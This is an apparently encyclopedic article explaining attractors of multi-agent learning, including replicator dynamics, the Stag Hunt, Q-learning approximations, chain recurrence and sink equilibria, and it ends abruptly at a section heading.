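# Attractor States in Multi-Agent Training and Whether They Can Be Predicted

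## What an attractor of multi-agent learning is

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several programs, called agents, adjust their behaviour while they interact with one another. Each agent's adjustments change the conditions under which the others learn, and over many updates the group often settles into a lasting pattern. Two pricing programs may end up holding their prices high, or may keep repeating a cycle of undercutting each other and then raising prices. Such a pattern is an attractor if the learning process returns to it after a small disturbance. Researchers study attractors with tools from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under a fixed rule, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

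The agents mostly use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards the actions that brought more reward. If the policy is a neural network, learning changes its weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine which actions it chooses. Many agents train against copies of themselves, which is called self-play.

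A game is defined by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player. It is pure if every player picks a single action and mixed if any player randomises. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

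### Why several learners differ from one

When an agent learns alone, each sufficiently small and accurate update raises its average reward, so training cannot return to an earlier policy. Training may still stop at a mediocre policy, and which one may depend on the starting point.

When several agents learn together, there is generally no single quantity that all their updates improve. The exceptions are potential games, in which one function tracks how each player's payoff changes when only that player switches strategy. Garrido-Merchán treats the lack of such a quantity as the decisive difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning, and *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) lists it among the main obstacles to proving that joint learning converges.

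Two learners can move away from an equilibrium even when each always moves in the direction that improves its own payoff, given the other's current choice. Suppose one learner controls a number x and earns xy, while the other controls y and earns −xy. Each follows the slope of its own payoff, so the first changes x in proportion to y and the second changes y in proportion to −x. The point x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium because neither learner can gain by moving alone. Garrido-Merchán starts the pair at x = y = 1 with a step size of 0.1. After 200 steps, the distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1.41 to about 3.83. A smaller step size only slows the outward spiral.

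For any one agent, the same difficulty appears as non-stationarity, meaning that the other agents keep changing their policies during joint training. If those policies stayed fixed, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem. *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) connects non-stationarity with the oscillations and the sensitivity to settings that practitioners see. What is worth learning at a given moment depends on what the other agents have learned so far, which in turn depends on where all the agents started.

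### States, attractors and basins

The state space is the set of all possible joint states of the learners. For two players with two actions each, it is a square with one axis for each player's probability of choosing its first action. For neural networks, it has one dimension for every weight of every agent. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe training in this weight space as a pair of update rules. Each rule produces one agent's next weights from its current weights and recent experience. The rules are coupled because each agent's experience depends on both agents' policies. The learning dynamics is the rule that updates the joint state, and a trajectory is the path the joint state follows from a given start.

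Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, call a set of states attracting if it is surrounded by a region that no trajectory leaves and in which every trajectory converges to the set. They define an attractor as an attracting set that contains no smaller attracting set. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which learning converges to the attractor, and the boundary between two basins is a separatrix.

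Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement among mathematicians on a definition and proposed one that requires only that a random start have a positive chance of ending in the set. An attractor in this sense need not be stable. Stability means that a state that starts close enough to the attractor also stays close. For example, take the rule that moves an angle θ on a circle to θ + 1 − cos θ. Every start ends up at θ = 0, so zero is an attractor by Milnor's definition. It also meets the two-step definition above if the surrounding region is the whole circle. But zero is not stable, because an arbitrarily small disturbance can push the state just past it, and the state must then travel all the way round the circle to return. Most of the earlier definitions Milnor surveys require some form of stability. This requirement is useful for training, which is full of small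 disturbances.

An attractor can be a fixed point, where the learners no longer change, or a limit cycle, where they repeat the same loop of strategies. It can also be chaotic, in which case the learners keep moving within a bounded region but never return to the same state, and tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

A closed loop is a limit cycle only if nearby trajectories converge to it. Garrido-Merchán simulates rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamic, an equation in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff. The strategies circle the equilibrium on a closed loop set by their starting state. A small nudge moves them to a neighbouring loop, where they stay, so none of these loops is an attractor.

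### Nash equilibria that do not attract, and attractors that are not Nash

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Whether a point is an attractor depends on how the players' strategies change when all of them learn at once, and neither property implies the other.

The spiralling pair above has a Nash equilibrium that repels. Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that, more generally, the replicator dynamic with separate players conserves volume in a sense that rules out any attractor in the interior of the strategy space, where every action has positive probability. An equilibrium at which all players mix over all their actions is therefore never an attractor under this dynamic.

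Conversely, an attractor need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses a number x and earns x²/2 + 2xy, while the other chooses y and earns −3y²/2 − 2xy. If both follow the slope of their own payoff, then dx/dt = x + 2y and dy/dt = −2x − 3y. With y held at 0, the first player earns x²/2 and would gain by moving away from x = 0 in either direction, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. When both players learn, however, a rise in x above 0 pushes y below 0, and once y is below −x/2, the first player's slope turns negative and x falls back. Both eigenvalues of the joint system equal −1, so every trajectory converges to (0, 0).

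Such cases also occur outside contrived examples. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that gradient learning has non-Nash attractors and attracting cycles both in general games and in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also identifies a non-trivial set of games with Nash equilibria that gradient learners avoid from almost every starting point. Listing a game's Nash equilibria is therefore not a reliable way to find where training can end.

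### The Stag Hunt with one learner

In the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) sets the payoffs so that a hunter who chooses stag earns 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare always earns 3. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose stag, and also for both to choose hare.

Suppose that one learner trains in self-play, so that both hunters play stag with the same probability x. Stag then earns 4x on average and hare earns 3. The learner's overall average is 4x² + 3(1 − x), and the advantage of stag over that average works out as (1 − x)(4x − 3). Under the replicator dynamic, x changes at a rate of x times this advantage:

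dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

The rate is zero at x = 0, x = 0.75 and x = 1. Between 0 and 0.75 the last factor is negative, so x falls to 0. Above 0.75 it is positive, so x rises to 1. The attractors are therefore all-hare (x = 0) and all-stag (x = 1), and the separatrix is the point x = 0.75. That point is also a mixed Nash equilibrium, because stag and hare both earn 3 there. A learner that starts there stays, but any deviation grows. If the starting value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, 25% of runs start above 0.75 and reach all-stag. As Skyrms stresses, the dynamics always lead from a state close to all-hare back to all-hare, although both hunters would get a higher payoff from stag.

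The learner's average payoff can also fall on the way to hare. At x = 0.7 it is 2.86. Against the current partner, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2.8, so the update moves the learner towards hare. But the partner is a copy and moves too, so the average payoff drops to about 2.44 at x = 0.375 before rising to 3. The Stag Hunt is a potential game, so some quantity rises throughout, in this case 2x² − 3x. This quantity is different from the learner's payoff, and it is higher at all-hare (0) than at all-stag (−1).

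This version cannot cycle because its state is a single number that changes continuously under a fixed rule. The rule sets only one direction of change at each value, and returning to an earlier value would require passing through some value in both directions.

### Four meanings of prediction

Predicting the result of joint training can mean any of four things, and a method that works for one may be useless for the others.

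The least demanding prediction is a list of the possible attractors, which in the stag hunt example are all-hare and all-stag. This list rules out many other long-run outcomes, such as a learner that keeps hunting stag half the time, but it doesn't give the probability of reaching each attractor.

The probability of reaching each attractor depends on both the basins and the distribution of starting states. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) suggests using a basin's relative size as the likelihood of its outcome, which works when starting states are spread evenly. If every run of the Stag Hunt learner began between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, the chance of reaching stag would be zero, even though the stag basin fills a quarter of the state space. Biggar and Papadimitriou account for this dependence by treating a game as a function that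 turns a distribution over starting profiles into a distribution over attractors. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses a narrower measure, a "basin-entry probability" defined for stable Nash equilibria that meet some outside criterion, such as high total payoff. Basin size also depends on the learning rule. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* cites work by Golman and Page on extreme cases in which a basin is arbitrarily small under one rule and arbitrarily large under another.

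How long learning takes to settle is a separate question. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* leaves convergence rates within basins for further research. For the one-learner Stag Hunt, we can calculate the times by integrating the equation, with one unit of time equal to roughly 1/(learning rate) updates. The learner takes 2.9 units to reach x = 0.99 from x = 0.9, 7.3 units from 0.76, and 10.4 units from 0.751. If the slowest of these runs were stopped early, the learner would appear to have settled on a mixed strategy.

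The last meaning, knowing which change of settings would alter the result, is the most useful to a designer. If the payoff of hare is lowered from 3 to 2, the separatrix moves from 0.75 to 0.5, so a start at 0.6 now leads to stag. If the payoff is raised above 4, all-stag stops being an attractor. This second change is a bifurcation, which is a change in the number or stability of the attractors.

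Changing the settings of the learning algorithm can have similar effects even when the payoffs are fixed. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) studies two learners that start in the basin of one equilibrium of a coordination game and vary their exploration, the share of deliberate randomness in their choices. They never leave the basin as long as both keep exploration below a threshold. If either exceeds it, the pair moves to nearly random play, which lies in the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium, where each player makes the safer choice against a partner equally likely to do either thing (hare, in Skyrms's Stag Hunt). For a repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) shows that the basin of one equilibrium covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting configurations for every learning rate between 0 and 1. It also shows that a learning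 rate below 1 can enlarge this basin if the payoffs meet a certain condition and the players value future rewards highly enough and explore little enough.

### Attractors of training and attractors of interaction

In all these examples, learning changes the policy. Agents whose weights no longer change can also settle into patterns, because their memory or the conversation between them still changes.

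Two trained hunters play the Stag Hunt repeatedly, and each follows the same fixed rule of hunting stag only if the partner hunted stag in both of the last two rounds. The state is the pair's memory of those two rounds, which has sixteen possible values. If both hunted stag twice, they keep hunting stag forever. The other fifteen memories all lead to both hunting hare forever, so a single slip by one hunter is enough to end stag hunting permanently. Both hunting hare is an attractor of interaction, and replacing the memory with two rounds of stag by both would make them hunt stag again immediately. An attractor of training is in the weights, so clearing the memory does not change it.

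When language models interact, the state is the conversation so far and any notes the models keep. If a group of models converges on a shared name for an object while their weights stay fixed, the group has reached an attractor of interaction. When training continues, attractors of interaction and attractors of training affect each other, because the weights determine how the models respond to one another, and the rewards from those exchanges determine how the weights change next. An experiment on models that have finished training measures only their responses, so it doesn't show where further joint training would take them.

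## From a training algorithm to equations of motion

The replicator equation for the Stag Hunt specifies exactly how fast the probability of hunting stag changes at every moment. A training algorithm instead moves in separate steps and learns from random samples of play. If the steps are small, a differential equation for the average direction of learning can still approximate the algorithm. Many steps then pass before the strategies change much, and most of the randomness in those steps cancels out.

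### From multiplicative weights to the replicator dynamic

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest learning algorithms for games. A player keeps a positive weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of action i by exp(ηvᵢ), where vᵢ is the action's average payoff against the other players' current strategies and η is the step size. If xᵢ is the old probability of action i, the new one is

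xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(ηvᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(ηvⱼ)

When η is small, exp(ηvᵢ) is close to 1 + ηvᵢ. The numerator is then about xᵢ(1 + ηvᵢ) and the denominator about 1 + ηv̄, where v̄ = Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ is the player's average payoff. Dividing one by the other leaves, apart from terms of order η²,

xᵢ′ − xᵢ ≈ ηxᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)

Now let one unit of time stand for 1/η updates and let η shrink to zero. The limit is the general replicator dynamic:

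dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)

Each player has one such equation per action, and the equations are coupled because vᵢ depends on what the other players do. The approximation is good even at moderate step sizes. In the one-learner Stag Hunt at x = 0.7, a step with η = 0.1 lowers the probability of stag by 0.00422, and the replicator dynamic predicts 0.0042.

This algorithm has no noise, because the player knows the average payoff of every action, including those it did not choose. A reinforcement learner sees only the reward for the action it took, and Cross learning, a rule from 1973, works under that restriction. When an agent plays action i and earns a reward u between 0 and 1, it raises xᵢ by αu(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other probability xⱼ by αuxⱼ, where α is the learning rate. The agent plays i with probability xᵢ, so these rounds contribute αxᵢvᵢ(1 − xᵢ) to the average change in xᵢ. The rounds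 in which it plays another action contribute −αxᵢ times the sum of xⱼvⱼ over the other actions. The total is αxᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), the replicator step again.

A single Cross update often makes the worse action more likely, because any positive reward reinforces whichever action was chosen. Over 1/α updates, however, the average changes add up to a fixed amount, while the random errors typically add up to only about √α. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that Cross learning converges to the replicator dynamic over any fixed, finite stretch of time as α goes to zero. The theorem doesn't cover behavior as time goes to infinity, which claims about attractors describe.

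### Accumulated payoffs and a regularised choice

Multiplicative weights belongs to a larger family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a running total yᵢ of what each action i would have earned so far, and picks the mixed strategy x that maximises Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x). The regulariser h is a penalty that grows as the strategy becomes more lopsided. Without it, the player would always choose the action with the highest total and would switch abruptly whenever the lead changed. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies the continuous-time version, in which each total grows at the rate dyᵢ/dt = vᵢ, where vᵢ is the payoff action i would currently earn, and x is always the maximiser for the current totals.

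The regulariser determines the equation of motion. If h(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the maximiser is softmax, so xᵢ is proportional to exp(yᵢ) and ln xᵢ − ln xⱼ = yᵢ − yⱼ. This difference changes at the rate vᵢ − vⱼ. Only the replicator dynamic satisfies this for every pair of actions while keeping the probabilities summing to 1.

If h(x) = ½Σᵢ xᵢ² instead, and all actions are in use, each probability changes at the rate vᵢ minus the unweighted mean of the payoffs. For the Stag Hunt this gives dx/dt = (4x − 3)/2. The separatrix is still at 0.75, because the state is a single number and the sign of the payoff difference alone determines whether it rises or falls. The speeds differ. Starting from 0.7, this learner abandons stag completely after 1.35 units of time, while the replicator dynamic needs 3.8 units to bring the probability down to 0.01 and never reaches zero. In games with more dimensions,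 two such rules can also have different basins.

These algorithms are popular because they guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap between what the best single action in hindsight would have earned and what the player earned. In continuous time, as Abbadi and colleagues recount, a player's regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of h. For the softmax rule with two actions, the bound is ln 2, about 0.69, however long the game lasts. This guarantee applies only to totals over the whole history, so the strategies may still cycle.

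### Boltzmann Q-learning

In Q-learning, an agent stores an estimate Qᵢ of the value of each action i. In the Boltzmann version, it plays action i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T). The temperature T controls exploration. When T is high, the agent plays all actions almost equally often, and when T is near zero, it almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. After playing i and receiving a reward r, the agent adds α(r + γ max Q − Qᵢ) to Qᵢ, where max Q is its highest current estimate and the discount factor γ is the weight it puts on future rewards.

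Suppose that at every step all the estimates moved by their average amounts. The term γ max Q is the same for all actions, so it cancels out of the difference between two estimates, and Qᵢ − Qⱼ changes at the rate α[(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)]. The choice rule also implies that Qᵢ − Qⱼ = T(ln xᵢ − ln xⱼ). Substituting this and measuring time in units of T/α updates gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄) − Txᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

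The first part is the replicator dynamic. The rest is an entropy term, scaled by T, that makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely. The equation has a fixed point where xᵢ is proportional to exp(vᵢ/T). Game theorists call this point a logit quantal response equilibrium, and it approaches a Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player cooperates with probability 0.227 at T = 1, although the Nash equilibrium is pure defection. Changing T can also create or remove attractors, as a later section describes.

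The entropy term comes from the −Qᵢ in the update, which makes old rewards fade from the estimates. Follow-the-regularized-leader adds up rewards without letting old ones fade, so its softmax version has no entropy term. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* makes this explicit by using separate parameters for memory loss and for the agent's sensitivity to what it has learned, with perfect memory as a special case.

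Ordinary Q-learning, however, updates only the estimate for the action the agent took. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) traces the contrary assumption, that all estimates update together, to a 2003 derivation by Tuyls and colleagues, who did not state it. In 2010 Kaisers and Tuyls noticed that the equation did not match the algorithm, and changed the algorithm to fit. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning uses a larger learning rate for actions the agent rarely plays, to make up for their less frequent updates.

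Goll and colleagues instead changed the equation to fit the ordinary algorithm. An agent updates Qᵢ only when it plays i, so the average change per step is αxᵢ(vᵢ + γ max Q − Qᵢ). With the extra factor xᵢ, the discount term no longer cancels, and no equation in the probabilities alone can describe the learning. For two players with two actions each, the state consists of four estimates instead of two probabilities. Two runs can therefore start with the same policies but behave differently because their estimates started at different levels.

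The correction matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.01, T = 1 and γ = 0.8. The simpler equation predicts that both players' cooperation probabilities settle at 0.227 within a few hundred steps. In one run of the ordinary algorithm, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps, then began oscillating and never stopped. The four-estimate model reproduces both the long cooperative phase and the oscillations. Its rest point corresponds to the same 0.227, but at T = 1 that point stops being an attractor once γ exceeds about 0.75, and a limit cycle forms around it. The oscillations occur because a change in one player's behaviour changes the values of both of the other player's actions, but the estimate for the rarely played action adjusts slowly.

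### Where a noisy algorithm can end up

Stochastic approximation is the theory of noisy step-by-step updates, and it covers the infinite future that the theorem on Cross learning leaves out. Write the algorithm as

x(n + 1) = x(n) + aₙ[F(x(n)) + noise]

where F is the average direction of change, aₙ is the size of step n, and the noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far. In the 1990s the mathematician Michel Benaïm proved a general result for such algorithms. It requires that the noise and the states stay bounded, that F be reasonably smooth, and that the steps shrink to zero at a suitable rate. Steps of size 1/n qualify: they become small enough for the noise to average out, yet their sum is infinite, so learning never runs out of distance it can travel. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the states that the algorithm keeps coming back to form an internally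 chain transitive set of the differential equation dx/dt = F(x).

A chain is a path that alternates between following the equation for a long time and making a tiny jump. A set is internally chain transitive if a chain leads from every point of the set to every other without leaving the set, however small the jumps have to be and however long the stretches between them. A point is chain recurrent if such a chain leads from the point back to itself.

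In the one-learner Stag Hunt, the chain recurrent points are x = 0, x = 0.75 and x = 1. A tiny jump takes the learner away from 0.75, but no chain of tiny jumps brings it back, so each of the three points forms its own set. By Benaïm's result, noisy learning with shrinking steps must converge to one of them. Ruling out 0.75 requires the further argument that noise keeps pushing the learner off the separatrix.

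The limit set can also be much larger than the set of points where noiseless learning ends. In the continuous version of the earlier circle example, an angle θ moves at the rate 1 − cos θ, and noiseless learning always ends at θ = 0. But a tiny jump past zero sends the angle all the way round, so the whole circle is internally chain transitive. Benaïm's result therefore does not rule out a noisy learner going round the circle repeatedly.

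Chain recurrence therefore captures everything that this kind of noisy learning can converge to. In a series of papers in the 2010s, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed it as the basis for a new solution concept, or definition of a game's outcome. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) sets out three criteria for a solution concept: play from almost every starting point should converge to the outcome and stay there, the outcome should exist in every game, and it should be efficient to compute. The Papadimitriou–Piliouras proposal meets the first. Nash equilibria cannot replace the chain recurrent set, because *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games they omit part of it and so miss some of the long-run behaviour. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes the wider programme as an effort to treat the limit behaviour of natural learning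 dynamics as the "meaning of the game".

The chain recurrent set is hard to compute. In a general dynamical system, as *Swim till You Sink* explains, it can fall into infinitely many separate components of unbounded complexity. For the replicator dynamic, the payoffs offer a starting point for the computation, which the next section describes. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* also objects that a slight change to the dynamics can drastically change the chain recurrent set. In rock-paper-scissors, a series of tiny jumps leads from any of the replicator dynamic's closed loops to any other, so every interior point is chain recurrent. If a slight change to the equation makes the loops spiral outwards, only the equilibrium remains chain recurrent in the interior. The paper therefore recommends the coarser Morse decomposition, which groups the recurrent behaviour into a few regions and records the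 one-way movement between them.

### Games with states

In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on the environment's state, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. An agent must therefore judge an action partly by the state it leads to. Temporal-difference learning does this by moving the agent's old estimate of an action's value a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, (1 − γ)r + γV, where r is the reward just received and V is the estimated value of the next state. Q-learning is one form of this method.

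The environment's state and the agents' policies change at the same time, which makes the learning hard to analyze. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) separates the two processes. Its agents play a batch of K rounds with fixed policies, average what they have learned about each action in each state, and then update. While the policies stay fixed, each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each of the others, and over a long batch the environment spends a predictable share of its time in each. As K goes to infinity, the averages become exact and the noise disappears. The agents also try every action in every state during each batch, so they update all their estimates together, as the simpler Q-learning equation assumes.

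With only one environmental state, the resulting rule makes xᵢ′ proportional to

xᵢ exp[(α/T)(vᵢ − T ln xᵢ)]

This is a multiplicative-weights step of size α/T in which vᵢ − T ln xᵢ replaces the payoff. With several states, the payoff part also includes the discounted value of possible next states. The method covers Q-learning and two related algorithms: SARSA, which values the next state by the action the agent takes there, and actor-critic learning, which keeps separate value estimates for the states. In games with two agents, two actions and two states, Barfuss and colleagues found fixed points, cycles and chaos.

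The equation describes agents that learn from large batches. According to Goll and colleagues, later work by Barfuss found that it agreed well with the algorithm for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not for smaller ones. At K = 1 the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, with the complications caused by its update frequencies. Barfuss and colleagues also cite earlier studies of finite batches in which the remaining noise changed the attractor, for example by producing oscillations.

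### Large populations on a graph

Tracking every agent separately becomes impossible in a large population. Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, describe the population as a whole. Their agents are the nodes of a graph, and each agent plays a separate two-player stochastic game with each of its k neighbours. The derivation begins with a stochastic differential equation for the list Q of one agent's estimates:

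dQ = μ(Q) dt + √Σ(Q) dξ

Here μ, the drift, is the average rate of learning, dξ is a small random shock, and Σ sets the size of the shocks and the correlations between them. For action a in state s, the drift is the product of four quantities:

μ = α · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] · x · δ

Here p is the share of the agent's games that are in state s, so the bracketed term is the probability that at least one of its k games is in that state. The agent then chooses action a with probability x, and δ is the average gap between its new and old estimates. The factor x is the update frequency that Goll and colleagues restored to ordinary Q-learning.

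A Fokker-Planck equation extends this description from one agent to the whole population. It describes how the density of agents at each value of Q changes over time. The drift moves the density, and the shocks spread it out. To use the equation, one must know who each agent's neighbours are, who their neighbours are, and so on indefinitely. Geng and colleagues avoid this with a pair approximation, which assumes that the distribution of a neighbour's other neighbours depends only on that neighbour. Another equation describes how the games move between states.

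The game state changes at a rate that does not depend on α, while the drift is proportional to α and the spreading to α². If α is small, the game states reach a steady distribution before the estimates have moved much, and the spreading becomes negligible. Each agent's estimates then follow a deterministic path, even though the agent still chooses its actions at random.

Geng and colleagues tested the theory on a prisoner's dilemma with a rich and a poor state. Cooperating costs 0.5 in both states and gives the partner 5 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor one. The probability that the rich state comes next is 0.8 after mutual cooperation and 0.3 otherwise. In simulations of 100 agents on a lattice, with α = 0.001 and γ = 0.8, the game states matched the predicted distribution within one time step. The average policies then followed the predicted curves to full cooperation in both states.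 When the benefit was 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge.

The main text presents the match in plots of averages over ten runs and doesn't quantify the error. Those runs were nearly identical, so they test whether the theory predicts the path to one outcome, but not whether it predicts which of several attractors a run will reach. The separation of speeds held for learning rates below about 0.001. Agents with more neighbours learned faster, because averaging over k neighbours has the same effect as learning from a batch of k rounds.

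### Where the equations stop describing the algorithm

Practical training often keeps the step size constant, or stops shrinking it at some small value. Benaïm's result then no longer applies, because the noise never dies out and can eventually carry the learners out of an attractor. Even without noise, the terms of order η² that the derivation dropped add up to an error of order η over the 1/η steps in a unit of time. In rock-paper-scissors, the sum of the two players' Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measures distance from the equilibrium, stays constant under the replicator dynamic. When Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights on the same game with η = 0.1, this sum grows from 0.036 to 1.202 in 2,000 steps. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) cites proofs that in zero-sum games discrete steps can drive play to the boundary of the strategy space and make it chaotic.

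Small populations cause a different error, because an equation for a density of agents assumes enough agents for individual luck to average out. In a group of ten, a few unusual runs of rewards can shift the whole group. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) point out in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this randomness can move a finite population between equilibria that are completely stable under the replicator dynamic.

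Many deep-learning agents also use a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw examples for each update. Some of those examples come from rounds in which the other agents had older policies. Each update therefore depends on past policies as well as current ones, so the contents of the buffer are part of the state. An equation that uses only the current probabilities leaves out this delay, and the delay can turn a smooth approach to equilibrium into an oscillation.

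Function approximation, the use of a neural network in place of a table of estimates, breaks another assumption. An agent with a table can change its estimate for one action in one state without changing the others, but a network uses the same weights for many states, so learning from one state alters behaviour in others. Two networks can also produce the same policy from different weights and respond differently to the same reward, so knowing the current policies is not enough to predict the next ones.

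### Averages and individual runs

Rudd-Jones and colleagues object to averaged models more generally, because a model can describe the overall trend correctly and still misdescribe individual agents' behavior. Suppose that noisy Stag Hunt learners all start at the separatrix and half end up at each attractor. Their average probability of hunting stag is then 0.5, but none of them stays at that value. Oscillating runs that are out of step also average to a nearly flat line. Goll and colleagues ran into this problem when plotting their simulations, so they grouped the runs by endpoint before averaging them.

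Rudd-Jones and colleagues propose keeping the noise in the model and studying the long-run distribution of an agent's parameters. If the distribution is concentrated around one point, the agent has reached a noisy fixed point. If it forms a smeared ring, the agent may be in a quasi-cycle, an oscillation that would die out in the averaged equation but is sustained by noise. This method requires running the algorithm first, and the paper does not prove that a given algorithm design leads to a particular attractor. In the paper's experiments on small matrix games, the replicator dynamic generally matched the agents' behavior.

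The averaged models remain useful because they take little computation to solve and give the same answer every time. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss et al., 2024) explains that simulations of multi-agent learning often require a lot of computing power and produce noisy results that are hard to interpret. Equations also let researchers check the stability of a state directly, without waiting for a run to leave it. In the four-estimate model of Goll and colleagues at γ = 0.97, two players that start out equally cooperative, at 0.9, stay near mutual cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation could run. Cooperation would therefore look stable in a simulation, but the equations show that no fixed point exists there.

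## Finding candidate attractors from the payoffs

One method lists candidate attractors of the replicator dynamic from the payoff table, using only the order of each player's payoffs. The list is exactly right in several large classes of games, but in others, whether a candidate is an attractor depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

A preference graph has one node for every pure strategy profile. An arrow joins two nodes if and only if the profiles differ in exactly one player's action, and it points to the profile in which that player earns more. If the player earns the same in both, arrows run in both directions.

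A sink equilibrium, or sink, is a group of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. Every finite game has at least one, because a walk along the arrows must eventually enter a group it cannot leave. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta.

In the Stag Hunt with two separate learners, the first hunter earns 0 at (stag, hare) and would earn 3 by switching to hare, so an arrow leads to (hare, hare). The second hunter earns 3 and would earn 4 by switching to stag, so another arrow leads to (stag, stag). The arrows from (hare, stag) lead to the same two profiles. No arrow leaves (stag, stag) or (hare, hare), so each is a sink on its own. A sink with only one profile is a strict Nash equilibrium, at which any player who switches alone earns less.

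In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. From (heads, heads), the second player switches to tails, then the first switches to tails, then the second switches back to heads, and then the first does too. The four profiles form one cycle, so the game has one sink, which contains all four.

Shapley's game, from 1964, has a sink that lies between these extremes. Each player picks A, B or C, and both earn 0 if they pick the same letter. If the letters differ, one player earns 2 and the other earns 1. The first player gets the 2 at (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), and the second gets it at the other three profiles. At (A, B) the second player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to C. At (A, C) the first player can then do the same by switching to B. Continuing in this way gives the cycle

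(A, B) → (A, C) → (B, C) → (B, A) → (C, A) → (C, B) → (A, B)

Arrows lead from the three matching profiles into this cycle, and none lead back, so the six profiles in the cycle form the only sink. Shapley used the game to show that fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour, can fail to converge to an equilibrium. Biggar and Shames point out that he specified how each player ranks the outcomes but gave no payoff matrix.

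The nodes are pure profiles, but learners usually play mixed strategies. The content of a set of pure profiles consists of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to members of the set. In Matching Pennies, the content of the sink is the entire square of mixed strategies. In Shapley's game, it is a loop of six line segments. On each segment, one player keeps to a single action while the other mixes between two.

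The graph doesn't show where the separatrix lies. Lowering the payoff for hare from 3 to 2 moves the separatrix of the one-learner Stag Hunt but changes none of the graph's four arrows.

### The cost of finding the sinks

To build the graph, a program holds the other players' actions fixed and sorts the remaining player's payoffs. It needs only the arrows between neighbours in this ranking, since the rest follow from them. A standard graph search then finds the sinks in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, the whole computation takes time almost linear in the size of the payoff table. Computing a mixed Nash equilibrium from the same table is much harder, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

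The obstacle is the size of the payoff table. With n players and m actions each, the table has mⁿ profiles and n payoffs for each profile. For players with two actions each, a ten-player table has 10,240 payoffs and a thirty-player table has about 32 billion. Memory also makes the table larger. A hunter whose rule depends on the last two rounds must choose an action for each of sixteen possible memories, so it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pure strategies. Two such hunters have about 4.3 billion profiles.

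Many large games have a short description, such as a formula for the payoffs, that replaces the full table, but their sinks can still be hard to find. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a 2008 result that, for many such descriptions, even basic questions about sinks are PSPACE-complete. This means the questions are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Volume conservation

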